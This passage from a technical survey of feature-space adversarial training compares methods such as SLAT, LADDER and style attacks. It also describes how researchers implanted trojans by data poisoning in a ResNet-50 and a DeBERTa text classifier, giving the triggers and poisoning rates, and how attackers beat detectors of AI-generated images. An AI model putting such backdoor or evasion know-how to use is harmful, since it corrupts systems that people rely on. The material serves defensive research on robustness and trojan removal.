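Park and Lee connect this penalty to the weakness of FGSM on losses that are far from linear. The second derivatives are the main source of nonlinearity. They approximate the matrix of second derivatives by the gradient multiplied by its own transpose, so the second-order term for a perturbation ε becomes (ε · ∇L)². This term is at most ‖ε‖₂² ‖∇L‖₁², so smaller gradients make the loss closer to linear and the FGSM step more reliable.

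The measurements fit this account. Networks trained with SLAT had smaller gradients at the perturbed layers than networks trained with other methods, and their loss rose almost linearly along the adversarial direction. In networks that collapsed, the gradients at an image and at a slightly altered copy of it suddenly stopped agreeing just as robustness disappeared.

But the penalty cannot be the whole explanation. The same calculation gives plain FGSM training, which perturbs only the pixels, a penalty on the pixel gradient, yet FGSM training still collapses. The calculation also assumes that the loss is nearly linear, which stops being true in a collapse, so it describes a network that has not collapsed better than it explains how a network avoids collapse.

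The rescaling problem also applies to SLAT because its hidden step size is fixed. Hidden gradients may be smaller only because the features are larger, so the pixel attacks are a better guide to robustness.

#### Robustness and training time

Park and Lee trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, perturbing the pixels and two early hidden layers. They attacked the complete network through its pixels at 8/255, using AutoAttack and 50-step PGD with ten random restarts. Gradient alignment, one of the alternatives they compared, adds an explicit penalty to FGSM training when the gradients at nearby points disagree. Training times are for one graphics card:

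| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD on pixels | 84.86% | 51.63% | 48.65% | 383.2 |
| FGSM with gradient alignment | 82.88% | 48.90% | 46.22% | 297.9 |
| FGSM | 87.42% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 100.5 |
| FGSM from a random start | 90.76% | 3.90% | 0.44% | 99.7 |
| SLAT | 85.91% | 47.06% | 44.62% | 104.6 |

SLAT took 4% longer than FGSM and avoided the collapse. Compared with seven-step PGD training, which took 3.7 times as long, SLAT's robust accuracy was about four points lower and its clean accuracy was one point higher. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100, where accuracy under AutoAttack was 23.02% for SLAT and 26.00% for PGD training, and on Tiny ImageNet, where it was 16.38% and 18.78%.

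SLAT's scores under PGD and AutoAttack differ by 2.4 points, slightly less than the 3.0 points for PGD training. This makes it unlikely that the method only obstructs gradient-based attacks.

In the table, seven-step PGD training on pixels alone gave 48.65% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost the same as the 49.12% that Kumari and colleagues' network reached after training with hidden-layer attacks. The two networks differ in depth and training schedule, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it strengthens the suspicion that the 44% baseline in the fine-tuning experiment would have been easy to improve.

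#### Early layers and late layers

The choice of hidden layers decided whether SLAT worked at all. Park and Lee always perturbed the pixels and varied the other layers, which they took from the ends of the network's four groups of layers:

| Hidden layers perturbed | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups 1 and 2 | 85.91% | 47.06% | 44.62% |
| Groups 3 and 4 | 84.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
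| All four groups | 81.41% | 47.3% | 43.58% |

Perturbing only the later groups did not prevent the collapse. Perturbing them along with the early groups lowered clean accuracy by more than four points and the AutoAttack score by one, compared with perturbing the early groups alone. Park and Lee conjecture that the loss needs to be close to linear from the early layers onwards, because all the later layers sit above an early one. A perturbation near the output regularises only the few layers above it, so the lower layers can still distort the pixel gradients.

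This seems to be the opposite of what Kumari and colleagues found, since their gains grew with depth for most of the network, but the two methods serve different purposes. Kumari and colleagues started with a network that was already fairly robust to ten-step PGD, and their pixel attack was strong enough to keep it robust. SLAT is meant to keep training with a one-step pixel attack from failing, and that failure may begin well below the last layers. Neither result favours the penultimate features, because the gains from fine-tuning had begun to shrink by the last layers and using SLAT on the late layers alone did not help.

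One-step training has improved since 2021 without hidden perturbations. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 for a method that changes only the shape of the pixel step and uses 1.42 times the compute of FGSM training. NuAT, the best one-step method in the same comparison, reaches 50.10%. These figures come from a different training set-up from SLAT's, and the first method's clean accuracy is about 78%, well below SLAT's 85.91%. Even so, the lead over SLAT in robust accuracy is about five points, so SLAT's hidden perturbations are now one of several workable cures for catastrophic overfitting and no longer the strongest.

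## Turning perturbed features back into training images

Adding a perturbation to a hidden layer has two drawbacks. The perturbed features may not correspond to any image, and the layers below the perturbation only ever process the clean image. Some researchers avoid both by training a decoder, a network that turns features back into pixels. They perturb an image's features, decode the result into a new image, and train the whole classifier on it with the original label:

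min over θ of Σᵢ L( f(G(zᵢ + δᵢ)), yᵢ )

Here zᵢ is the feature vector of image xᵢ, δᵢ is the perturbation and G is the decoder. The extractor now processes the altered image from the first layer on, so training can reduce how far such alterations move the features.

The budget limits δᵢ but not the pixel distance between the original and decoded images, which can be many times 8/255. Decoders also rebuild images imperfectly, so the pixels change even when δᵢ is zero. If the perturbation moves the features far enough into another class, the decoded image may actually show that class, which makes the original label wrong.

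### LADDER

Zhou, Tsang and Yin (2022), in *LADDER*, perturb penultimate features along an adversarial direction. The name stands for Latent Boundary-guided Adversarial Training. Starting from an ordinary trained network, the method works as follows:

1. Record the penultimate features of the training images, and train G to rebuild each image from its features.
2. Fit a linear support vector machine (SVM), which finds the flat boundary with the widest margin between two classes. Its normal d is the direction perpendicular to that boundary. An attention layer gives each feature a weight, β.
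3. Move an image's features to z + εβd, where ε sets the size of the step, and decode the result.
4. Retrain the network with equal weight on the clean and decoded images.

The SVM's normal should be close to w_j − w_y, the direction that the margin formula gives for a linear head. Zhou and colleagues cite a proof that the last layer of a network trained with cross-entropy converges to an SVM. But the decoder G needs neural collapse to be incomplete, because after a full collapse it could produce only one picture per class.

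The main baselines retrain the same network on images made with pixel attacks, including PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a very small change that produces a wrong label. These are the accuracies for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.99% | 58.02% | 56.87% | 42.31% |
| LADDER | 85.92% | 58.26% | 60.18% | 47.75% |
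| PGD images | 79.12% | 70.71% | – | 69.37% |
| Carlini–Wagner images | 84.53% | 76.90% | 79.46% | 77.55% |
| TRADES | 74.32% | 73.49% | 73.89% | 73.79% |
| TRADES with LADDER | 80.70% | 75.83% | 77.04% | 76.78% |

Zhou and colleagues made the attacked images without access to the defended networks, so these are black-box results. The test is weak, because the undefended network still has 42.31% accuracy under AutoAttack, while a white-box AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of such networks to roughly 0%.

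Even in this easier test, LADDER offers a poor trade-off on CIFAR-10. Training on Carlini–Wagner images gives 1.4 points lower clean accuracy than LADDER but almost 30 points higher accuracy under AutoAttack. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LADDER does worse than some baselines here, and attribute this to the difficulty of generating natural images. Adding LADDER to TRADES looks more promising. It raised clean accuracy by six points and accuracy under AutoAttack by three, but Zhou and colleagues did not repeat this comparison with white-box attacks.

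LADDER preserved clean accuracy better on simpler images. On the MNIST digits, its clean accuracy was 99.12%, compared with 99.13% for ordinary training and 90.79% for training on PGD images. Its effect on robustness varied by dataset. Accuracy under transferred PGD attacks rose from 29.93% to 49.20% on MNIST and from 13.90% to 27.60% on CelebA, a set of face photographs that the network classifies as smiling or not smiling. On the SVHN house numbers, it fell slightly, from 17.16% to 16.82%.

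Zhou and colleagues judge the methods mainly by their average rank across clean images and several attacks, and LADDER ranks first on SVHN and CelebA. But ranks don't show how large the differences in accuracy are. In the white-box tests on MNIST, LADDER has the best average rank, yet its accuracy under PGD is only 9.02%, about chance level, compared with 76.28% for a network trained on FGSM images.

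The boundary's direction also mattered less than the method's name suggests. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the SVM's normal with random noise, accuracy under transferred PGD on MNIST rose to 56.87%. On SVHN and CelebA, the noise did slightly worse than the normal under PGD. But replacing the hidden-layer attack with noise removed nearly all of the gain in Kumari and colleagues' experiments.

Zhou and colleagues also used LADDER's decoded images as an attack. On SVHN, the undefended network classified 42.48% of them correctly, the network trained on PGD images 39.12%, and the network trained with LADDER 74.04%. Training on pixel attacks gave no protection against these images. Some of the errors may not be real, though. In the paper's examples, a handwritten 2 gradually turns into a 3 as ε grows, and a person would struggle to label the shapes in between.

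### An attack on style

A perturbation is less likely to change an image's label if it leaves the content alone. In *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack by Style Perturbation*, Xu, Tao and colleagues (2021) try to do this by changing only the style, such as the vividness of the colours or the sharpness of the outlines. They follow research on style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the manner of a painting, in defining style as the mean and spread of each channel across the image, and content as the pattern that remains.

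The features come from the early and middle layers of a separate network, a pretrained VGG-19, and not from the classifier under attack. The attack changes the value B at each position in channel c to

B′ = s_c (B − μ_c) + m_c μ_c

where μ_c is the channel's mean. The attacker chooses the factors s_c and m_c, which scale the spread and the mean. For untargeted attacks, each factor must lie between 1/1.5 and 1.5. If a channel has a mean of 2 and a value of 3 at some position, setting s_c to 1.5 and m_c to 1 changes that value to 3.5. This budget is relative to the channel's own statistics, so rescaling the features does not affect it.

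Xu and colleagues train the decoder on pairs of images from the same class, so that it learns to combine the content of one with the style of the other. To attack a classifier, they decode the altered features, feed the image to the classifier and use its gradient to adjust the factors. This is a white-box attack. They tried it on networks with pixel-space adversarial training, and also measured accuracy on decoded images whose style they had not changed:

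| Defended network | Clean | PGD | Decoded, style unchanged | Decoded, style attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 77.84% | 41.43% | 77.35% | 7.05% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 84.97% | 54.02% | 84.01% | 8.64% |
| ImageNet, PGD training with feature denoising | 61.25% | 12.50% | 64.00% | 1.25% |

The fourth column is a control. Decoding alone barely affected accuracy, so the drop in accuracy came from the change of style, not from poor reconstruction.

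The attacked images are far outside the pixel defence's budget, so its fall to 1.25% on ImageNet does not mean that it fails within that budget. On a scale from 0 to 1, Xu and colleagues measured a largest pixel change of 0.03 for PGD and 0.86 for the style attack. Much of the style attack's change comes from the decoder, which alone produced a largest change of 0.88, but the attack also increased the ℓ2 distance from 44.67 to 54.89, compared with 9.24 for PGD.

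The changes are subtle but visible. In a study with 110 participants, people saw an original and an altered image for three seconds and picked the more realistic one. If they could not tell the two apart, they would pick the altered image 50% of the time. They picked it 41.9% of the time on average, and about 36% of the time at the strength used for untargeted attacks.

### Training on style attacks

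In a preliminary experiment, Xu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 against three different attacks: their style attack, PGD, and a "semantic" attack that alters texture. They then tested each network against all three, and against a fourth attack that shifts the colours of the whole image. The last four columns give the attacks' success rates on 1,000 test images, so lower is better:

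| Training | Clean accuracy | Style attack | Colour attack | Texture attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 100% | 62.2% | 100% | 99.6% |
| PGD | 78.1% | 94.0% | 65.1% | 78.8% | 44.2% |
| Texture attack | 76.9% | 95.7% | 69.9% | 66.2% | 62.5% |
| Style attack | 82.4% | 73.3% | 48.3% | 92.7% | 92.7% |

Training against style attacks gave little protection against pixel attacks, and vice versa. Style training lowered the success rate of style attacks by 27 points but that of PGD, a pixel attack, by only 7. PGD training lowered the success rate of PGD by 55 points but that of style attacks by only 6.

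Training against one attack did give some protection against others that seem similar. Style training reduced the colour attack's success by 14 points, and texture training reduced PGD's by 37 points, slightly more than it reduced the texture attack's. Xu and colleagues suggest that texture attacks and PGD share part of their attack space, which seems plausible because both can add fine patterns to an image, whereas the style attack scales whole channels.

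They also note that style training improved robustness less than PGD training, each measured against its own attack. They suggest this may be because their study was only preliminary or because training in feature space is inherently harder. The comparison also favoured PGD training. They trained the PGD model for 100 epochs at 8/255 and tested it at the easier 4/255. They ran style training for only 25 epochs because it takes so much computation, and tested it with a stronger attack than they used in training, with 2,000 optimisation steps instead of 400.

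More computation might therefore narrow the gap, but more attack steps in training would probably not be enough. Increasing the steps from 50 to 200 lowered the style attack's success rate from 83.2% to 73.7%, but increasing them to 400 lowered it only to 73.3%. With 200 steps, a deeper network lowered the rate to 66.4%, and a wider one made little difference.

Training a classifier to resist changes in image style may not require a decoder. *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations* introduces a layer that adversarially perturbs feature statistics during training, without turning the perturbed features back into pixels. Fine-tuning with this layer made networks more robust to unfamiliar styles and image corruptions.

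### Why protection carries over so poorly

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) gives a geometric explanation. It assumes that natural images lie on or near a surface, called the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than pixel space. A good decoder produces only images near this surface, while a pixel attack can move an image away from it.

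One test of where pixel attacks lead used a dataset of letters in 1,000 fonts, for which the generating process was known exactly. For each attacked image, a search for the nearest image that this process could produce with the same letter and font almost always returned the original. The attacks had therefore moved the images nearly perpendicular to the manifold of images the process can produce. A cruder test on handwritten characters gave a similar result.

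If this also holds for photographs, training on decoded images teaches a network about changes along the manifold but very little about the perpendicular direction that pixel attacks use. Such training should still improve clean accuracy, because new test images also lie near the manifold. Stutz and colleagues found this improvement on their datasets. They trained a separate decoder for each class to keep the labels correct, which LADDER does not do.

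Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, ran the clearest test on natural images. They trained StyleGAN, an image generator, on photographs from ten broad ImageNet categories. They then found the generator's closest match to each photograph and used these matches as the dataset, so that every clean image lay exactly on the generator's manifold. Attacks could change either the pixels, by up to 4/255, or the code from which StyleGAN produces the image, by up to 0.02 in each coordinate. The results are for ResNet-50 networks under 50-step white-box attacks:

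| Training | Clean | Pixel attack | Code attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Pixel attacks | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| Code attacks | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| Both | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

Training on code attacks raised clean accuracy by more than three points but did not protect the network against pixel attacks. Training on pixel attacks gave slight protection against code attacks, much as PGD training did against the style attack of Xu and colleagues.

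Training on both pixel attacks and code attacks kept nearly all of the pixel robustness, most of the robustness to code attacks and the gain in clean accuracy. It also helped against some attacks absent from training. Accuracy under a fog attack was 31.78%, compared with 19.76% for pixel training alone. The pattern was similar when Lin and colleagues tested the networks on the original photographs, which StyleGAN can only approximate. Accuracy under pixel attacks was 0.35% after training on code attacks alone, 34.63% after training on both and 37.32% after training on pixel attacks alone.

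A decoder that can alter fine detail might cover more of the changes pixel attackers make. *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021) perturbs StyleGAN's codes at several levels, from fine detail to overall structure, and reports greater robustness to a wide range of attacks. In recent work, though, image generators mostly help pixel robustness by supplying extra images for pixel-space adversarial training. Huang and colleagues improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet by using such images and also aligning the classifier's features with those of a diffusion model during training.

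## Perturbing the last feature map of an ImageNet network

Feature-space training has so far protected networks poorly against small pixel changes unless the training also included pixel attacks. Casper and colleagues tried to use it instead to protect a network against failures its developers had not anticipated. In the talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper explains that language models have far too many possible inputs to check, so testers search for likely failures, and some failures always remain undiscovered.

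To test a defence against unforeseen failures, researchers need failures that they know about but leave out of training. On ImageNet, Casper and colleagues used hidden faults that they had implanted themselves and types of attack that they had left out of training.

### Eight implanted trojans

A trojan, or backdoor, is a behaviour implanted in a network so that a particular input feature, called the trigger, produces an unexpected output. The usual way to implant one is to poison the training data by mislabelling some images that contain the trigger. Ordinary test images rarely reveal the trojan, because few or none of them contain the trigger.

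Casper and colleagues implanted eight trojans in a ResNet-50, using a recipe developed for testing interpretability methods in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023). Four of the trojans are each triggered by a patch, a 64 × 64 pixel picture that is pasted into the image at a random position and covers about 8% of a 224 × 224 image. The recipe poisons one image in 3,000 for each patch, and it blurs the patch's edges so that the network can't just learn to detect a sharp border.

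The other four trojans use a natural feature as their trigger. The poisoning changes the labels of some images that already contain a certain object, about one image in 1,500, without altering the pixels. The network then learns, for example, to classify a picture containing a fork as a cicada.

The earlier network had these eight trojans and four others triggered by an image's style. Its clean accuracy was 2.9 points lower after the poisoning, and the eight triggers worked at these rates:

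| Trigger | Type | Works on | Wrong label | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | Any image | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Any image | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | Patch | Wallets | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolves | Goose | 92.0% |
| Fork | Natural feature | Any image | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | Natural feature | Any image | Bucket | 38.7% |
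| Sandwich | Natural feature | Any image | Cellphone | 37.2% |
| Donut | Natural feature | Any image | Spoonbill | 42.8% |

The rates in the later network may differ somewhat, but the natural-feature trojans were probably much weaker than the patches there too.

### Three ways to fine-tune

Casper and colleagues then fine-tuned the poisoned network for one epoch on clean ImageNet images with correct labels. They compared three treatments:

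1. Pixel-space adversarial training, with PGD on the images.
2. Feature-space adversarial training, with PGD on the output of the last residual block, just before average pooling.
3. Random noise added to the same features, with the same norm as the feature attack.

They repeated each treatment with several budgets and tested the network at several points during each run. The feature-space treatment used no pixel attacks and updated the weights both below and above the perturbed layer. No treatment used the patches or the held-out attacks.

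They chose the layer by trying several and looking for high clean and robust performance, but they do not specify which attacks they used to measure robustness in this search. If they used the held-out attacks, those attacks had some influence on the method, and the comparison somewhat favours feature-space training.

### What an attack on this layer can change

The last block of a ResNet-50 produces a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 channels, or 100,352 numbers. Only average pooling and the linear layer lie above it, and both are linear, so the attack is nearly the same as one on the penultimate features. Let a_p be the features at grid position p and δ_p the perturbation there. With W and b for the weights and biases of the linear layer, the class scores are

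W · (1/49) Σ_p (a_p + δ_p) + b = Wz + b + Wδ̄

where z is the usual vector of penultimate features and δ̄ is the average of the 49 perturbations. Only this average affects the scores. An ℓ∞ budget of ε on the grid is therefore equivalent to the same budget on the penultimate features. An ℓ2 budget of ε is equivalent to a budget of ε/7, because an attacker gets the most from it by making the same change at all 49 positions.

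The equivalence is not exact, because Casper and colleagues also clip the perturbed features to lie between the smallest and largest values among all the unperturbed features in the batch. A ResNet block ends in a ReLU, so the smallest value is normally zero, and an attack cannot lower a feature that is already zero. The upper limit is looser. If the largest value in the batch is 12, the attack may push a feature that normally stays below 1 up to 12, provided the budget allows.

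Clipping is meant to keep the attack out of irrelevant parts of feature space, but it cannot keep out every impossible feature vector. Each number may be within the normal range while the combination is one that no image produces. Casper and colleagues accept this and describe feature attacks as a relaxation of input attacks. In optimisation, relaxing a problem means searching a larger set than the one of interest. Suppose S is a set of inputs that should all get the label y, and their features all lie within ε of h(x). Then

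max over x′ in S of L( g(h(x′)), y ) ≤ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( g(h(x) + δ), y )

If the network classifies correctly under every feature perturbation in the ball, it also classifies every input in S correctly, including inputs nobody has thought of. This is the best argument for allowing impossible features. But it only applies to failures that lie inside the ball, and a patch that makes the network label almost any picture "bullfrog" may move the features too far.

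The linear head also makes the random-noise control very weak. Noise at the 49 positions largely cancels when the network averages them, and the remainder has no particular direction. Ignoring the clipping, random noise typically changes the difference between two class scores about 317 times less (√100,352) than the worst perturbation of the same ℓ2 length. The noise runs are therefore close to ordinary fine-tuning. They can show whether more training on clean images would have been enough, but they don't separate the effect of an adversarial direction from that of any large disturbance.

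### Measuring the trade-off

Each saved version of the network has a clean accuracy and a robust accuracy, and training often raises one while lowering the other. Casper and colleagues therefore compare each treatment's best trade-offs, known as its Pareto frontier. A version belongs to the frontier if no other version is better on both measures.

Suppose version A loses one point of clean accuracy and gains six points of robust accuracy, version B gains one point of clean accuracy and two of robust, and version C loses two points of clean accuracy and gains four of robust. A is better than C on both measures, so C is not on the frontier. A and B are both on it, because a developer could reasonably prefer either. The area under the frontier summarizes the trade-offs in one number, which grows as the best versions improve.

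Feature-space training improved this area more than pixel-space training did in all three tests:

| Test | Extra improvement over pixel-space training |
|---|---|
| Held-out attacks | 68% |
| Patch trojans | 68% |
| Natural-feature trojans | 1.5% |

When Casper and colleagues plotted all three treatments together, every version on the frontier came from feature-space training, in each of the three tests.

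The percentages compare improvements in area, so they are not percentage points of accuracy. If pixel-space training enlarged the area by 10 units, a figure of 68% means feature-space training enlarged it by 16.8. When the pixel-space improvement is small, even a small absolute advantage can produce a large percentage. The plots show changes in accuracy during fine-tuning, not the levels reached.

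Casper and colleagues also chose the frontier versions with hindsight, by testing all the versions on the failures in question. A developer who doesn't know which attacks are coming can't do this, and would have to choose a layer, a budget and a stopping point in advance. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that feature-space training is less predictable than pixel-space training and takes more effort to configure, and that they know of no principled way to set its budget.

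### The held-out attacks

The unfamiliar attacks come from *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019). Most of them visibly alter an image but leave its subject recognisable. One adds snowflakes and adjusts the intensity of each, another warps the image, and a third overlays the rings of wood grain. They all use PGD to adjust the settings of the effect instead of changing the pixels directly. Casper and colleagues used 18 of these attacks and left out FGSM and PGD on pixels, because the pixel-space treatment had used attacks of that kind in training.

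Kaufmann and colleagues give the attacker white-box access. Casper and colleagues do not say whether they recomputed the attacks for each fine-tuned version or reused the same attacked images. Recomputing them would be the harder test.

Kaufmann and colleagues' own results give an idea of the accuracies involved. They tested ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with eight of the attacks at medium strength:

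| Training | Clean | PGD at 4/255 | Average over eight unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| Pixel attacks, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| Pixel attacks, ℓ2, budget 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |

An ordinary ResNet-50 has almost no resistance to these attacks, and its score stays low even after training meant to resist them. Casper and colleagues used more attacks, possibly at other strengths, so their scores will differ. Still, the 68% advantage may well be only a few points of accuracy.

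In the table, pixel-space training improves robustness to unfamiliar attacks, but most of the networks that Casper and colleagues trained on pixel attacks were less robust to the held-out attacks than the network they started from. They see no conflict, because some of their pixel-space runs did improve robustness. Training for only one epoch may partly explain why most runs reduced it. That is little time for an ordinary network to adapt to pixel attacks, and partway through, it may have lost some of its old features without having learned robust ones. A longer pixel-space run would have been a stronger baseline.

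### Robustness that PGD would not detect

The experiment supports a claim about unfamiliar attacks and trojans. It does not show resistance to standard PGD or AutoAttack, which Casper and colleagues did not test, and robustness to unfamiliar attacks does not guarantee robustness to these. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern convolutional network trained without adversarial attacks, averaged 19.2% in Kaufmann and colleagues' test, more than either of the adversarially trained ResNets, but its accuracy under PGD was 0.0%.

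CutMix pastes part of one training picture into another to reduce overfitting. It involves no attacker, but it raised both the clean accuracy of a ResNet-50 and its robustness to unfamiliar attacks. Feature-space training might work in much the same way. A-FAN, which also perturbed the last block of a ResNet, raised clean accuracy but gave almost no protection against PGD, so the fine-tuned ResNet-50 may well fail a PGD test too.

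Feature rescaling is unlikely to explain the gains. Casper and colleagues also tried a normalised budget, which grows with the features, and got similar results. Larger features alone would also not have made the network more accurate on attacked images.

### Why patches and forks gave different results

Training against feature attacks could remove a patch trojan without using the patch, because it favors smaller head weights, as the margin formula implies. Suppose the smiley patch activates a few channels that clean images, including those of real bullfrogs, rarely activate. Ordinary fine-tuning then hardly changes the weights on these channels. A feature attack can activate the channels directly, so that training reduces their influence, whereas a small pixel attack may never activate them.

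This is conjecture, and it would not work for every trojan. If the patch produced exactly the features of a real bullfrog, the head would give both the same output, so the extractor would have to change instead.

The recipe created natural-feature trojans by relabelling roughly 850 ImageNet images for each trigger. Those images have their correct labels in the clean training set, so any fine-tuning on it counteracts the trojans, for example by showing the network pictures containing forks that are not labelled as cicadas. This probably explains why the choice of perturbation made almost no difference for these trojans. The patch result is the better test of the method because the clean images don't contain the patches.

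### A smaller gain on text

Casper and colleagues ran a similar experiment on DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model they trained to recognise descriptions of people being injured. They implanted eight trojans by repeating eight mislabelled sentences 250 times each, then fine-tuned the model on clean text. The held-out attacks were texts that people wrote to fool such classifiers.

Feature-space training improved the area under the frontier by only 1.1% more than the alternative for the held-out texts and 1.0% more for the trojans. Some of the best versions came from the other treatments, although feature-space training did best where clean and robust performance were most evenly balanced. The treatments also differed less here, because words cannot change by tiny amounts. The input attack instead perturbed the vectors that represent the words, which are already inside the model.

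The best layer also differed between the two models. It was the third of 24 in the text classifier and the last one before pooling in the ResNet-50. In a language model that generates text, feature-space training removed trojans better than training with the input attack on one dataset and worse on another, and all three treatments entrenched a trojan further under some settings. Later work has mainly studied language models, including classifiers that read their internal features.

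## The robustness feature adapter and the role of the attacker's knowledge

Developers often build an image classifier by downloading a large public network, freezing its weights and training only a small extra module, called an adapter, for their own task. In *Robustness Feature Adapter for Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) defend such a classifier by training the adapter on perturbed features, and they propose keeping the adapter secret. This defence works very well against an attacker who uses only the public network, but most of the protection disappears when the attacker also has the adapter.

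### How the adapter works

The method perturbs the backbone's features at one layer, g, and inserts the adapter at a later layer, d. In most of the CIFAR-10 experiments, the backbone is an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, g is 3 and d is 4. The perturbation comes from k steps of PGD, each of which changes every feature by

α = η · mean |z_g|

where z_g stands for the features at layer g and the mean is over a batch. No feature can therefore change by more than kη times the mean activation. With ten steps and η = 0.01, the value for layer 1, the limit is 10% of the mean. For layer 3, η is 0.035 and the limit is 35%. The network cannot escape this budget by scaling up its features, because the budget grows with them.

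The backbone carries both the clean and the perturbed features forward to layer d. There, two small autoencoders (networks that compress their input and rebuild it) extract a "robust" and a "non-robust" component from each. Three losses train them:

1. A first classifier reads the robust component and has to give the true label, whether or not the features were perturbed.
2. A second classifier reads the non-robust component. It has to give the true label for clean features, but for perturbed features it has to repeat the backbone's wrong answer.
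3. A triplet loss keeps the two kinds of component apart.

The triplet loss compares three vectors, an anchor a, a positive example p and a negative example n:

max( ‖a − p‖ − ‖a − n‖ + τ, 0 )

The anchor is the robust component of the clean features, the positive example is the robust component of the perturbed features, and the negative examples are non-robust components. The loss is zero when the anchor is closer to the positive example than to the negative example by at least the margin τ. For example, if τ is 1 and the anchor is at distance 1 from the positive example and 3 from the negative example, the loss is zero. If the negative example moves to a distance of 1.5, the loss is 0.5.

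After training, only the autoencoder for the robust component remains. It rewrites the features at layer d, and the rest of the backbone classifies the result. Wu and colleagues either freeze the backbone throughout or alternate between training the adapter alone and training both.

The training attack uses gradients through the backbone but not through the adapter. Because the backbone is frozen, the adapter learns to correct a fixed attack, which gives an image the same perturbation each time it appears, apart from the effects of batching and any data augmentation. In ordinary adversarial training, the attack changes as the network learns to resist it.

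### The same defence against two attackers

Wu and colleagues test the adapter in a gray-box setting, where the attacker makes adversarial images for the public backbone alone, and in a white-box setting, where the attack runs through the backbone and the adapter together. The table compares the results with those for a network that had pixel-space PGD training. All attacks change the pixels of CIFAR-10 images by up to 8/255:

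| Defence | Attack made on | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter on a frozen, ordinary backbone | Backbone only | 93.8% | 93.1% | 92.8% |
| Adapter on a frozen, ordinary backbone | Backbone and adapter | 93.8% | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| Pixel-space adversarial training | An ordinary network | 85.7% | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Pixel-space adversarial training | The defended network | 85.7% | 56.0% | 48.4% |

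The adapter's true robust accuracy is therefore at most 2.5%. Nearly every test image has a small perturbation that fools the defended classifier, but the gray-box attacker did not search for it. The frozen-extractor argument predicts this result, since no later module can separate features that an attacker can make overlap.

The adapter's lead in the gray-box test comes almost entirely from its higher clean accuracy, because both defences lose only about one point when the attack targets an ordinary network. In the white-box test, however, pixel-space training keeps 48.4% accuracy, while the adapter keeps almost none.

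The separation of features also contributes little. With only the first classifier's loss, the adapter had 90.4% accuracy under gray-box AutoAttack, 2.4 points less than with all three losses. The separation is not complete either. On a measure of dependence that runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1, the two components of clean images scored 0.032 with the adapter at layer 3 but 0.506 at layer 4. Wu and colleagues chose layer 4 because it was about 10% faster.

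Their gray-box comparison includes another defence with a similar history, the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD), which cleans an image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. HGD has 57.7% accuracy under AutoAttack in that comparison. But Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, had already reduced its accuracy on ImageNet to 0%, with a budget of only 4/255, by running unmodified PGD through the denoiser and classifier together.

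Extra modules can pass this kind of test when the rest of the network is robust. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) adds denoising blocks inside an ImageNet network and lets the attacker follow gradients through them. The blocks still improved robustness, but every network in that study was adversarially trained in pixel space.

### Can the adapter stay secret?

Wu and colleagues argue that the gray-box setting is realistic, because anyone can download the backbone while the developer keeps the adapter private. They suggest encrypting the adapter, which is feasible because it is small. Other papers make similar assumptions, including *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026), which defends against attackers who use a public encoder to make images that fool whatever classifiers people build on it.

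*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) says that a defence may hold some secrets, but they should be easy to replace if they leak and impossible to extract by querying the system. The adapter probably meets the first condition, since it trains in about 25 epochs. Whether it meets the second is doubtful, because an attacker can learn a lot about a classifier from its outputs.

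The attacker may not need the secret, because someone who has read the paper could train a similar adapter on the public backbone and attack that. This is still a gray-box attack, but Wu and colleagues did not try it. Their attacker treats the backbone as if it had no defence. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to an attacker who is unaware of the defence a bare minimum, and Athalye and Carlini point out that even a black-box attacker can know which defence is in use.

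A stand-in for the secret part can make a large difference. Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone is All You Need*, attacked detectors of AI-generated images, each with a frozen public transformer and a private two-layer head. The attacker knew the backbone but not the head. These are the success rates at 8/255 for detectors built on three backbones:

| Attack | CLIP | Swin | DINOv2 |
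|---|---|---|---|
| On the backbone's features directly | 50% | 51% | 28% |
| Through a newly trained linear layer | 83% | 84% | 49% |
| Through a stand-in head trained with text prompts | 100% | 99% | 56% |
| White-box PGD | 100% | 100% | 62% |

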